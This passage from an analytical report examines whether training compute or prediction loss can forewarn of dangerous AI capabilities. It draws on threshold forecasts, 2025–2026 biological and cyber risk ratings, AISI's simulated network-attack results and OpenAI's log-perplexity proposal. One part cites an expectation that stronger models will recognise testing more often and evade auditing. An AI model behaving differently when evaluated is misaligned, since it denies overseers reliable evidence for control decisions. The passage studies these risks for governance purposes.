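| Brain-sized neural network, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Computation in all animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude, and each has a wide range around it. In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (AXRP, 2021), Cotra said the whole distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Her largest source of uncertainty was horizon length, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. In her formula, the compute needed rises in proportion to horizon length.

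In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the total compute requirement. He also estimated the gap between AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

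Davidson's range is wide because his evidence conflicted. He guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which suggests about 5 orders of magnitude. Comparing brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggests only about 2. So even when AI had just reached the lower milestone, an observer would not know whether the upper one was two or sixteen ordinary steps away.

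The resulting dates are spread just as widely. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a set of results from running Davidson's model many times with different assumptions, gives a 10 per cent chance that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks arrives by 2029, and a 10 per cent chance that it arrives in 2100 or later.

METR's model starts from the automation of AI research and development itself:

share of tasks automated = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

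E is the effective compute of the best model, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with compute. METR assumes that 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50 to 73 per cent automation would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. It also assumes that in January 2026 AI could automate 25 to 50 per cent of the tasks.

Combining the extremes of these assumptions puts 50 per cent automation 0 to 2 orders of magnitude beyond the best model of that month, and 99 per cent automation 3 to 10.4 orders of magnitude beyond it. The 50 per cent estimate is less uncertain because it requires less extrapolation. METR describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses" and says the two key uncertainties are how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks and how to measure algorithmic progress.

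Newer forecasts rely on tests of existing models instead of comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much effective compute would be needed for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all of a leading AI company's programmers.

The estimate is still very uncertain. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. His forecast puts 40 per cent of the probability in the five years from mid-2027, an average of 8 percentage points a year. With a new leading model every four months, each would have less than a 3 per cent chance of being the first automated coder. These dates reflect uncertainty about the speed of progress as well as the threshold, so they cannot be converted exactly into orders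 of magnitude of training compute. But METR found that changing one assumption, whether each further doubling of task length gets easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. At the present rate of growth, that change equals at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, or three ordinary steps. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways to estimate the compute needed, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI already speeds up their work. It combines the results in a weighted mixture, which gives a wider range than any single method when the methods disagree.

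These estimates all concern very broad capabilities. The uncertainty may be smaller for a narrower capability that current models have nearly reached. But *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, says that nobody knows how many FLOP any notable dangerous capability needs.

### The chance that the next model crosses

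Suppose that no model has crossed a threshold yet, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next W orders of magnitude of effective compute. If the next model is a step of s orders of magnitude, then:

chance that the next model crosses = s / W

With a step of 0.5 and a W of 6, the chance is 8 per cent. Both inputs are illustrative, though 6 is close to several published ranges. The next table applies the formula to those ranges, treating all values in each as equally likely.

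| Estimate | Width of the range (orders of magnitude) | Chance for each step of 0.5, once models reach the range |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | 22 | 2% |
| Davidson, from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks | 7 | 7% |
| METR, 99 per cent of AI research automated | 7.4 | 7% |
| METR, half of AI research automated | 2 | 25% |

Each step that turns out to be safe rules out part of the range. After n safe steps, the chance that the next one crosses the threshold is s / (W − n × s). The chance also rises under other distributions. The last column of the next table is based on a normal distribution centred 2 orders of magnitude ahead of today's best model, with a standard deviation of 2, excluding the part that models have already passed.

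| Safe steps so far | Equally likely over 6 orders of magnitude | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 13% | 20% |
| 8 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |

After a long run of safe models, the next one can therefore be more likely to cross the threshold than earlier ones were, even though the step up in compute is no larger.

Safe steps can also be reassuring when a forecaster is divided between two quite different views of where the threshold is. Suppose a forecaster puts a 50 per cent chance on the threshold being within the next order of magnitude, and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude. The chance of crossing is 28 per cent for the first step and, if that is safe, 38 per cent for the second. If both are safe, the nearby range is ruled out and the chance for the third step falls to 6 per cent.

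If the distribution over the threshold is very wide, safe steps change it little. Cotra ruled out any compute requirement below about 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. She also gave less weight to values up to 10²⁷, reasoning that companies would already have paid for such a valuable model if it were that cheap. This removed about 30 per cent of the probability from her estimate based on a human lifetime and 10 per cent from the estimate with the shortest horizon, but less than 5 per cent from each of the others.

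The chance for each model also depends on how often developers release models. If they released them twice as often, with steps half as large, the initial chance per model would fall from 8 to 4 per cent, but the chance for the year would stay the same. With W at 6, growth of 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year gives a 20 to 25 per cent chance of a crossing in the first year. A single step as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have a 42 per cent chance of crossing the threshold.

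### What a confident alarm would require

To be 80 per cent confident that the next model will cross the threshold, a forecaster needs s / W to be at least 0.8. With a step of 0.5, W can be at most 0.63, so the forecaster must know that the threshold lies between the current model's effective compute and about four times that amount. None of the published ranges is close to that narrow.

An alarm can be justified at much lower odds. If the chance is 8 per cent, precautions are worth taking whenever they would prevent a harm at least 12 times as great as the burden they impose. But a forecaster who raised the alarm at every step would be wrong 11 times out of 12, and people might stop listening before the correct warning came.

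Even if we knew the threshold exactly, the forecast would be uncertain, because models with the same effective compute differ in ability. The table gives the chance of a crossing if a typical model would cross exactly at the threshold and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude. That figure is illustrative and near the low end of the plausible range for leading developers. The last column assumes that eight developers each train such a model and that their deviations are unrelated.

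| Effective compute of the run | Chance that one model crosses | Chance that at least one of eight crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 orders of magnitude below the threshold | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.5 below | 11% | 59% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 above | 89% | Nearly 100% |

One company could reasonably regard a run 0.5 orders of magnitude below the threshold as unlikely to cross it, but a regulator responsible for all eight companies should expect at least one crossing. If the spread is 0.5 instead of 0.4, a single model's chance of crossing rises to 16 per cent at 0.5 orders of magnitude below the threshold and 2 per cent at 1.0 below.

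At present, the residual spread matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold. Adding a spread of 0.4 to the normal distribution above only raises its standard deviation from 2 to 2.04. The spread becomes important when the threshold is known more precisely. With W at 0.63, the spread lowers the confidence of the alarm from 80 to 66 per cent.

### Are small steps reassuring?

Small steps limit how far a model can go past a threshold before anyone tests it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a step on a log scale, the first model to cross it will overshoot by half the step on average. For a step of 0.5 orders of magnitude, that model would have about 1.8 times the effective compute needed. For a 300-fold step, it would have about 17 times the effective compute needed, so it might be far more dangerous than a model at the threshold.

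Small steps also make it easier to catch a model that is close to the threshold. Suppose testers can recognise when a model is within 0.5 orders of magnitude of it. If each step is no larger than 0.5 orders of magnitude, at least one model will fall in that range before any model crosses the threshold. If the step is 2.5, the chance of this is only 20 per cent. A rule requiring new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, keeps the steps between tests small.

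The opposing argument is that small steps make it too easy to continue. A developer whose next model has an 8 per cent chance of crossing the threshold can reasonably say that it will probably be safe, and can say much the same about the model after that. Yet by the sixth model there is an even chance that one of them has crossed. No single decision looks reckless, and each safe result may make people more confident even as the danger grows.

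MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard, though it accepts that stopping too early would give up a great deal of value. The comparison is persuasive if the driver can't see ahead at all, but a driver who can see a few metres may be able to slow down and keep looking.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on what tests can detect. Smaller steps give more chances to stop if a test can measure how close a model is to the threshold. If a test can detect only models that have already crossed it, smaller steps reduce the overshoot but give no warning beforehand.

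### What testing the previous model adds

A good test can narrow W far more than another safe step does. For example, if a cyberattack has 20 stages that must all succeed, and the threshold is a 50 per cent chance of completing it, the model must succeed at 96.6 per cent of the stages. If the current model succeeds at 90 per cent of them in tests, its error rate per stage must fall from 10 to 3.4 per cent, or about 2.9-fold, to reach the threshold.

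Suppose results from earlier models show that the error rate halves with every 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The threshold is then between 1.1 and 2.3 orders of magnitude away, so W falls from 6 to 1.2. The next table compares the forecasts with and without this information, for steps of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Each figure assumes that all earlier models in the sequence were safe.

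| Model | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 8% | 0% |
| Second | 9% | 0% |
| Third | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 11% | 60% |
| Fifth | 13% | 100% |

The estimates of zero and 100 per cent are too confident because they leave out the residual spread. With a spread of 0.4, the chance that the next model crosses the threshold is about 1 per cent. Even so, the test replaces a nearly constant level of concern with a forecast that the next two models will probably be safe and the fourth may well not be.

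The example also shows why an all-clear is easier to justify than an alarm. For an all-clear on the next model, testers need only evidence that the threshold is more than one step away, but for an 80 per cent alarm they must locate the threshold to within 0.63 orders of magnitude. To do that here, they would have to establish that the error rate halves with every 0.8 to 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which would take careful measurements on several comparable models.

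In 2023, Davidson thought that even a model with 300 times the effective compute of the best one at the time would not be able to perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. A test that could support such a claim would give an all-clear for five ordinary steps. But Davidson's claim was an informal personal judgement, and he used it only to set a rough upper limit on his gap.

Tests narrow W much less when the model fails at every step, and a test may also wrongly clear a model. MIRI notes that testers often fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and that results may not carry over to real conditions. Suppose the estimated chance that a model has crossed the threshold is 8 per cent before testing, and the test misses three crossings in ten. If the test finds no crossing, the chance is still about 2.5 per cent.

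Information about compute becomes much more useful once tests have narrowed the range of possible thresholds. At the present rate of growth, a threshold 1.1 to 2.3 orders of magnitude away would be reached in nine months to two years. A developer can also compare the range with the estimated size of the next step. In the cyberattack example, a step of 0.5 orders of magnitude would stay below the threshold, but a step of 2 orders of magnitude would have a 74 per cent chance of crossing it.

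## Did training compute foretell the biological and cyber capabilities of 2025 and 2026?

Training compute gave little useful warning of these capabilities. Developers passed 10²⁶ FLOP a year before OpenAI first gave a model a high rating for cyberattack skill. GPT-5 got a high biological rating although it probably took less compute to train than the lower-rated GPT-4.5. Compute might have predicted the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview quite well, but nobody knew how much general ability a complete cyberattack required. Trends in cyber test results were more informative, but they would have predicted that Mythos Preview's level of skill would arrive about seven months later than it did.

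### The ratings and the models

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it could remove the main obstacles to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" if, roughly, it could attack many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic has a separate scale, on which ASL-3 is a set of stricter protections against theft and misuse.

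The table lists the main events in order. General ability is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for Mythos Preview, whose score and compute are both guesses by outsiders other than Epoch.

| Date | Model | Event | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI rates it Medium for chemical and biological risk | 137 | Probably more than GPT-5 |
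| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 because of chemical and biological risk | 143 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High in biology | – | No estimate |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI treats it as High in biology | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats it as High in cybersecurity | 156 | No estimate |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | First to finish a 32-step simulated network attack | About 161 | About 10²⁷ |
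| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI names it Critical in cybersecurity | 166 | No estimate |

The high biological ratings were precautions. OpenAI wrote in its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that it had no definitive evidence that either model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, only that it could no longer rule this out. The dates therefore mark when tests no longer reassured the companies, which may have been well before any model crossed the threshold. They still matter for a forecast because a company must have its safeguards ready by then.

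Each scored model has more general ability than the earlier ones, so anything that grew steadily over these 19 months, including the companies' revenue, would appear to predict the ratings. Only cases where a later model used less compute than an earlier one can properly test whether compute predicts them.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which was released less than six months before GPT-5. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller base model. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels the figure speculative.

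GPT-5 was nevertheless far more capable. Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 an ECI score of 137.2 (90 per cent interval: 131 to 139) and GPT-5 a score of 150. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 12 points, GPT-5 performed like a model with 12 to 27 times GPT-4.5's compute. The usual improvement in methods over those months would account for only about a third of the gap.

Any compute limit set between the two models would have flagged GPT-4.5, which OpenAI rated Medium, and missed GPT-5, which it treated as High. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, so the two ratings are not on exactly the same scale, but GPT-5 also had higher general scores. This is only one pair of models, and neither compute figure is public. Both models come from the same developer, however, so differences in skill between companies can't explain the result.

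ChatGPT agent fits the same pattern. OpenAI made it by combining a reasoning model with tools for browsing the web and running programs, and much of that work adds little or nothing to training compute.

OpenAI did predict the biological rating, but it based the prediction on tests of its models. In its February 2025 system card for deep research, an earlier research tool, it reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats and that it expected them to cross its High threshold soon. The first High rating followed five months later.

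### An alarm at 10²⁶ FLOP

Some policies use 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a threshold for extra scrutiny. xAI's Grok-3 reached more than four times that amount in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. That was 12 months before OpenAI's first High cyber rating, 14 months before Mythos Preview and 19 months before the Critical rating.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have given an early but vague warning of cyber capability. Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 would all have triggered it, but no model finished the simulated network attack until April 2026. If effective compute grew by 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, it rose 25- to 56-fold between Grok-3 and Mythos Preview. No one could have predicted from the threshold alone at what point in that increase the capability would appear.

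The line was a better predictor in biology, where Claude Opus 4 was slightly above it when Anthropic applied ASL-3. But GPT-5 was probably below it, and the compute estimates for both models are too rough to be sure which side they were on.

### The cyber results of April 2026

The best independent evidence comes from Britain's AISI. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

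Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The range had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence, since two equally good models would show a gap that large by chance more than a third of the time. The success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely.

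AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change the institute's assessment of frontier capabilities. The two versions presumably shared the same pre-training, so their FLOP totals probably differed little. Knowing the planned size of the training run would not have shown which capabilities each version would have.

### What compute could have predicted about Mythos Preview

Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. The two public guesses, about 10²⁷ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, are based on the company's probable supply of chips. Ryan Greenblatt published the guess of 10²⁷ in *My picture of the present in AI* in early April 2026, just before Anthropic announced the model.

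If training compute had grown four- to five-fold a year since GPT-4, the largest run of April 2026 would have used 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The guesses of Mythos Preview's training compute are on that trend or slightly below it. This is weak evidence that the real figure was on trend, because a guess based on a company's chip supply will usually stay close to the growth in chips.

Anthropic's own increase in training compute may have been large. If Mythos Preview used 10²⁷ FLOP, that would be a 6.7-fold rise from Claude Opus 4's 1.5 × 10²⁶ in less than 11 months, compared with about four-fold if compute had grown five-fold a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd says the two most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview's apparent lead are an unusually large increase in compute, and either chance or Anthropic catching up after lagging. His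 evidence on compute is that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.

A model with five times as many parameters would take 5 times the training compute if the number of tokens stayed the same, or 25 times if it grew in proportion. If Anthropic's previous large models took about as much compute as Claude Opus 4, the new total would be 7.5 × 10²⁶ to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That range includes Greenblatt's guess, but a company can also raise its price because chips are scarce or customers will pay more.

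If Todd is right, Anthropic's staff could have predicted the jump from the size of the planned training run. METR's later review is evidence against this, since it found that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. But the review covered a series of models, and one of them could still have had an unusually large run.

Someone who had known the figure of 10²⁷ in advance could have forecast an ECI score of 159 to 162. The extra compute since Claude Opus 4 would add 7 to 10 points, and 11 months of better methods would add about 9 more at the past rate. Todd cites an outside estimate of the model's score of about 161, which he has been told is slightly too high. The close match is partly luck, because estimates of the yearly gain from better methods vary widely. Still, compute and past progress together would probably have given a good forecast of the model's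 general ability.

Compute forecasts would not have shown that a model with an Epoch AI score near 161 could finish AISI's cyber range. GPT-5.5 scored 158 and could finish it, while GPT-5.4 scored 156 and could not, averaging no more than 16 steps. Epoch AI's intervals for the two scores overlap for most of their width. Turning a compute forecast into a cyber warning would have required knowing how much general ability the attack took, which could be learned only from the cyber tests themselves.

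In his post, Greenblatt correctly expected Mythos Preview to be significantly more capable, and thought larger or better pre-training was a substantial cause. He therefore expected the gains to feel especially large on skills that reinforcement learning does little to improve. But the most striking gain was in cyberattacks, where a program can check success and reinforcement learning works well. He also expected AI's cyber abilities to seem extreme to security professionals by the end of the year, but he based this on what models could already do and how well such tasks suited them.

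### What trends in cyber tests would have predicted

AISI also tracks the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A tenfold increase in task length would take 27 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

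The revised estimate did not depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even this faster trend. AISI describes their results as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

AISI put the task length for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Extending the two trends from that model gives 27 to 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which AISI estimates would take experts eight hours or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend, in which case this comparison somewhat overstates the surprise. But AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which lowers the scores of newer models the most. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that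 AISI couldn't calculate a task length.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and extends the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. A forecaster using the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of skill in about November 2026.

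Seven months of progress equals 0.7 to 0.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Models trained with similar compute differ in general ability by the equivalent of about 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, and by more on single skills. A seven-month surprise was therefore quite likely at some point, and better compute figures would not have prevented it.

Measured cyber skill jumped well above its trend, but general programming ability stayed close to its own. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's measurements of software tasks, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4. Yet according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI increasingly sees cyber skill as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.

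Even within cybersecurity, the size of the jump depends on the skill. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks, but could not tell whether it was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at 3.6 times the 2025 rate, but people were also searching much harder because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program already checked by others with AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

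### The warning in the unfinished attempts

The scores for separate steps were a better warning than the trends or training compute. If all 32 steps of AISI's range were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply 95.3 per cent reliability per step and a 21 per cent chance of completing the range.

| Model | Average steps completed | Implied reliability per step | Implied chance of finishing | Attempts finished |
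|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 21% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than this simple calculation implies, probably because some steps are harder than others. A single very hard step could have stopped several more models from finishing. But anyone with Claude Opus 4.6's results could have seen that halving its error rate might be enough for a complete attack, and that a next-generation model might well manage it. They would have had about two months' warning, the time between the two models.

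A comparable calculation isn't possible with FLOP because no compute figures exist for most of the models that AISI tested on the range.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber rating rose from High to Critical in seven months. If the company's training compute followed the five-fold yearly trend, it grew only about 2.6-fold in that time. Outsiders' estimates of the training compute of closed models can be wrong by much more than that, so they could not reliably distinguish a High model from a Critical one.

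General scores separate the two models more clearly but do not explain the rating. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra the highest score, 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164. Anthropic doesn't use OpenAI's levels, so we can't use the ratings to determine whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 was the more dangerous attacker.

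Real-world harm has not shown when a threshold was crossed either. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Restricted access and better defences may explain this as much as the limits of the models do.

Seven events from two companies cannot establish how well compute predicts danger in general. Three have no public compute estimate, and AISI's is the only result from an independent body. The developers could run a much better test because they know the training compute of all their models, including unreleased ones, and have their own cyber and biological scores for many of them.

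## Does a model's measured prediction loss give better warning than its compute?

Prediction loss is a better measure of a base model than training compute, because it reflects improvements in method that a FLOP count misses. But it gives less notice, because a developer knows the planned compute before a run starts and can only forecast the loss until training is under way. Both measures miss most of what post-training adds, and nobody worked out in advance which dangerous capability would appear at which loss.

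### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers share one measure of their base models, log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. OpenAI calculates it on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

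The table gives Pachocki's figures. The middle column converts each one into the typical probability that the model gives to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Capability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
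| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In the 0.68 to 0.70 window, he expects current auditing methods to work less well and models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

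He also admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. Most of the table is therefore a record of what OpenAI found afterwards. The last row is a forecast, but almost any impressive new skill would fulfil it.

### What a FLOP count misses

Suppose a company finds a method that reaches the same loss with a fifth of the compute. If it trains its next model with the usual amount of compute, the FLOP count stays the same while the loss falls. If it instead trains a model only as good as its last one, the FLOP count falls by 80 per cent and the loss stays the same. In both cases the loss correctly reflects how good the base model is, without a separate estimate of the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

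Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. Suleyman describes this as roughly similar to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data, with permission, and the models share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

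This is presumably the model the press calls MAI-Base-2. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. That comes to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation of each chip's peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Even this may be too high, because a model with 80 billion active parameters would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute.

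An alarm set at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore probably have missed this model, while one set at a log-perplexity of 0.82 would have caught it. Microsoft credits better methods. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that pre-training was 4 to 12 times as efficient in FLOP as for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, but this is Microsoft's claim about its own product. Microsoft was still post-training the model in October, so its low loss did not yet show that the finished model would match GPT-5.6 Sol.

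One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred log-perplexity to compute mainly because of gains in efficiency. Those gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and Pachocki thinks they could become much larger. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 suddenly began to solve important ones. Pachocki considers a similar run of discoveries in pre-training methods conceivable as early as 2027. Such discoveries would show up in a model's loss but not in its FLOP count.

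The prediction loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026. The company attributes most of the drop to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

The most serious objection is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reasoning training. Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity.

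Models with similar losses can differ widely in capability, if Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart is right. On that reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2, scored about 24 points more than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mowshowitz's reading also gives GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 similar losses, but their ECI scores are 137 and 158.

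Ranking models by loss would also have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, as ranking them by compute did. Mowshowitz's account of the chart suggests that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss on code than GPT-5 and was OpenAI's best predictor of code at the time. Yet it was apparently disappointing at writing code. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

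The cyber results of 2026 show the same problem. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack, and its loss was probably above 0.8, since its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at about 0.82. A limit at 0.8, where Pachocki places the transformative cyber abilities, would therefore not have stopped it. A limit at GPT-5.5's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 in February 2025, 14 months before any model completed the attack. An alarm at 10²⁶ FLOP would have given an equally early and equally vague warning.

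Pachocki answers that pre-training creates latent abilities, which later training and prompting bring out. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. If they are right, GPT-4.5's low loss was an early sign of what OpenAI could later build on a base model of that quality, but it didn't indicate how long that would take.

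### Ivanov's test on open models

If post-training keeps improving models whose base models have the same loss, a limit on loss will slow progress without stopping it. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimates how much progress would slow. He used 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. These were all the open reasoning models with an ECI score and a known base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine.

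Ivanov measured how well each base model predicted text, adjusted the result for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The value of c was 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval: 4.8 to 9.0). If two base models predict text equally well, the formula therefore gives the finished model that came out a year later a score 6.9 points higher. Over the same period, the best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year (90 per cent interval: 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing the two rates gives:

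6.9 / 13.3 = 52 per cent

The 95 per cent interval for this share is 35 to 75 per cent. If the result also holds under a cap, limiting the loss of base models would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A gain of 10 ECI points would take about 17 months instead of 9. Ivanov notes that this slowdown could still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

The formula fits the scores well, with loss and release date together accounting for 90 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.90). But the largest model in the sample has over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, and across such a wide range almost any measure of model quality would correlate with ability. Ivanov also fitted the formula to scores he already had, so it has not yet been shown to forecast new ones, which is harder.

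The fit also doesn't establish that loss is more accurate than compute, because Ivanov did not compare the two on the same models. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would allow part of that comparison. For now, the best available comparison is with Ho and colleagues, who found that models with similar compute gained nearly 10 ECI points a year. Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year is lower, as one would expect if loss captures some of the improvement in methods. But Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from about 2 to 38 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance or to the choice of models.

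Ivanov doubts that his result carries over to closed models. Their developers have far more compute for post-training, and under a cap they would put even more effort into post-training because they could no longer improve their base models. Progress at a fixed loss might then be faster than in his sample. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-4.5 by about 18 ECI points a year, but GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so part of that gain came from introducing reasoning training, which all the models in Ivanov's sample already had.

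He also tried other versions of the analysis. Using models from only one company could change the estimate noticeably, but 52 per cent stayed within the margin of error of every version.

### Tokenizers and test data

Different tokenizers can also make equally good models look unequal. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 250 tokens and another into 225. If a model using the first has a log-perplexity of 0.91 on the file, an equally good model using the second has 0.91 × 250 / 225 = 1.01. The second model would look worse than GPT-3.5 even though it predicts the file as well as the first model does.

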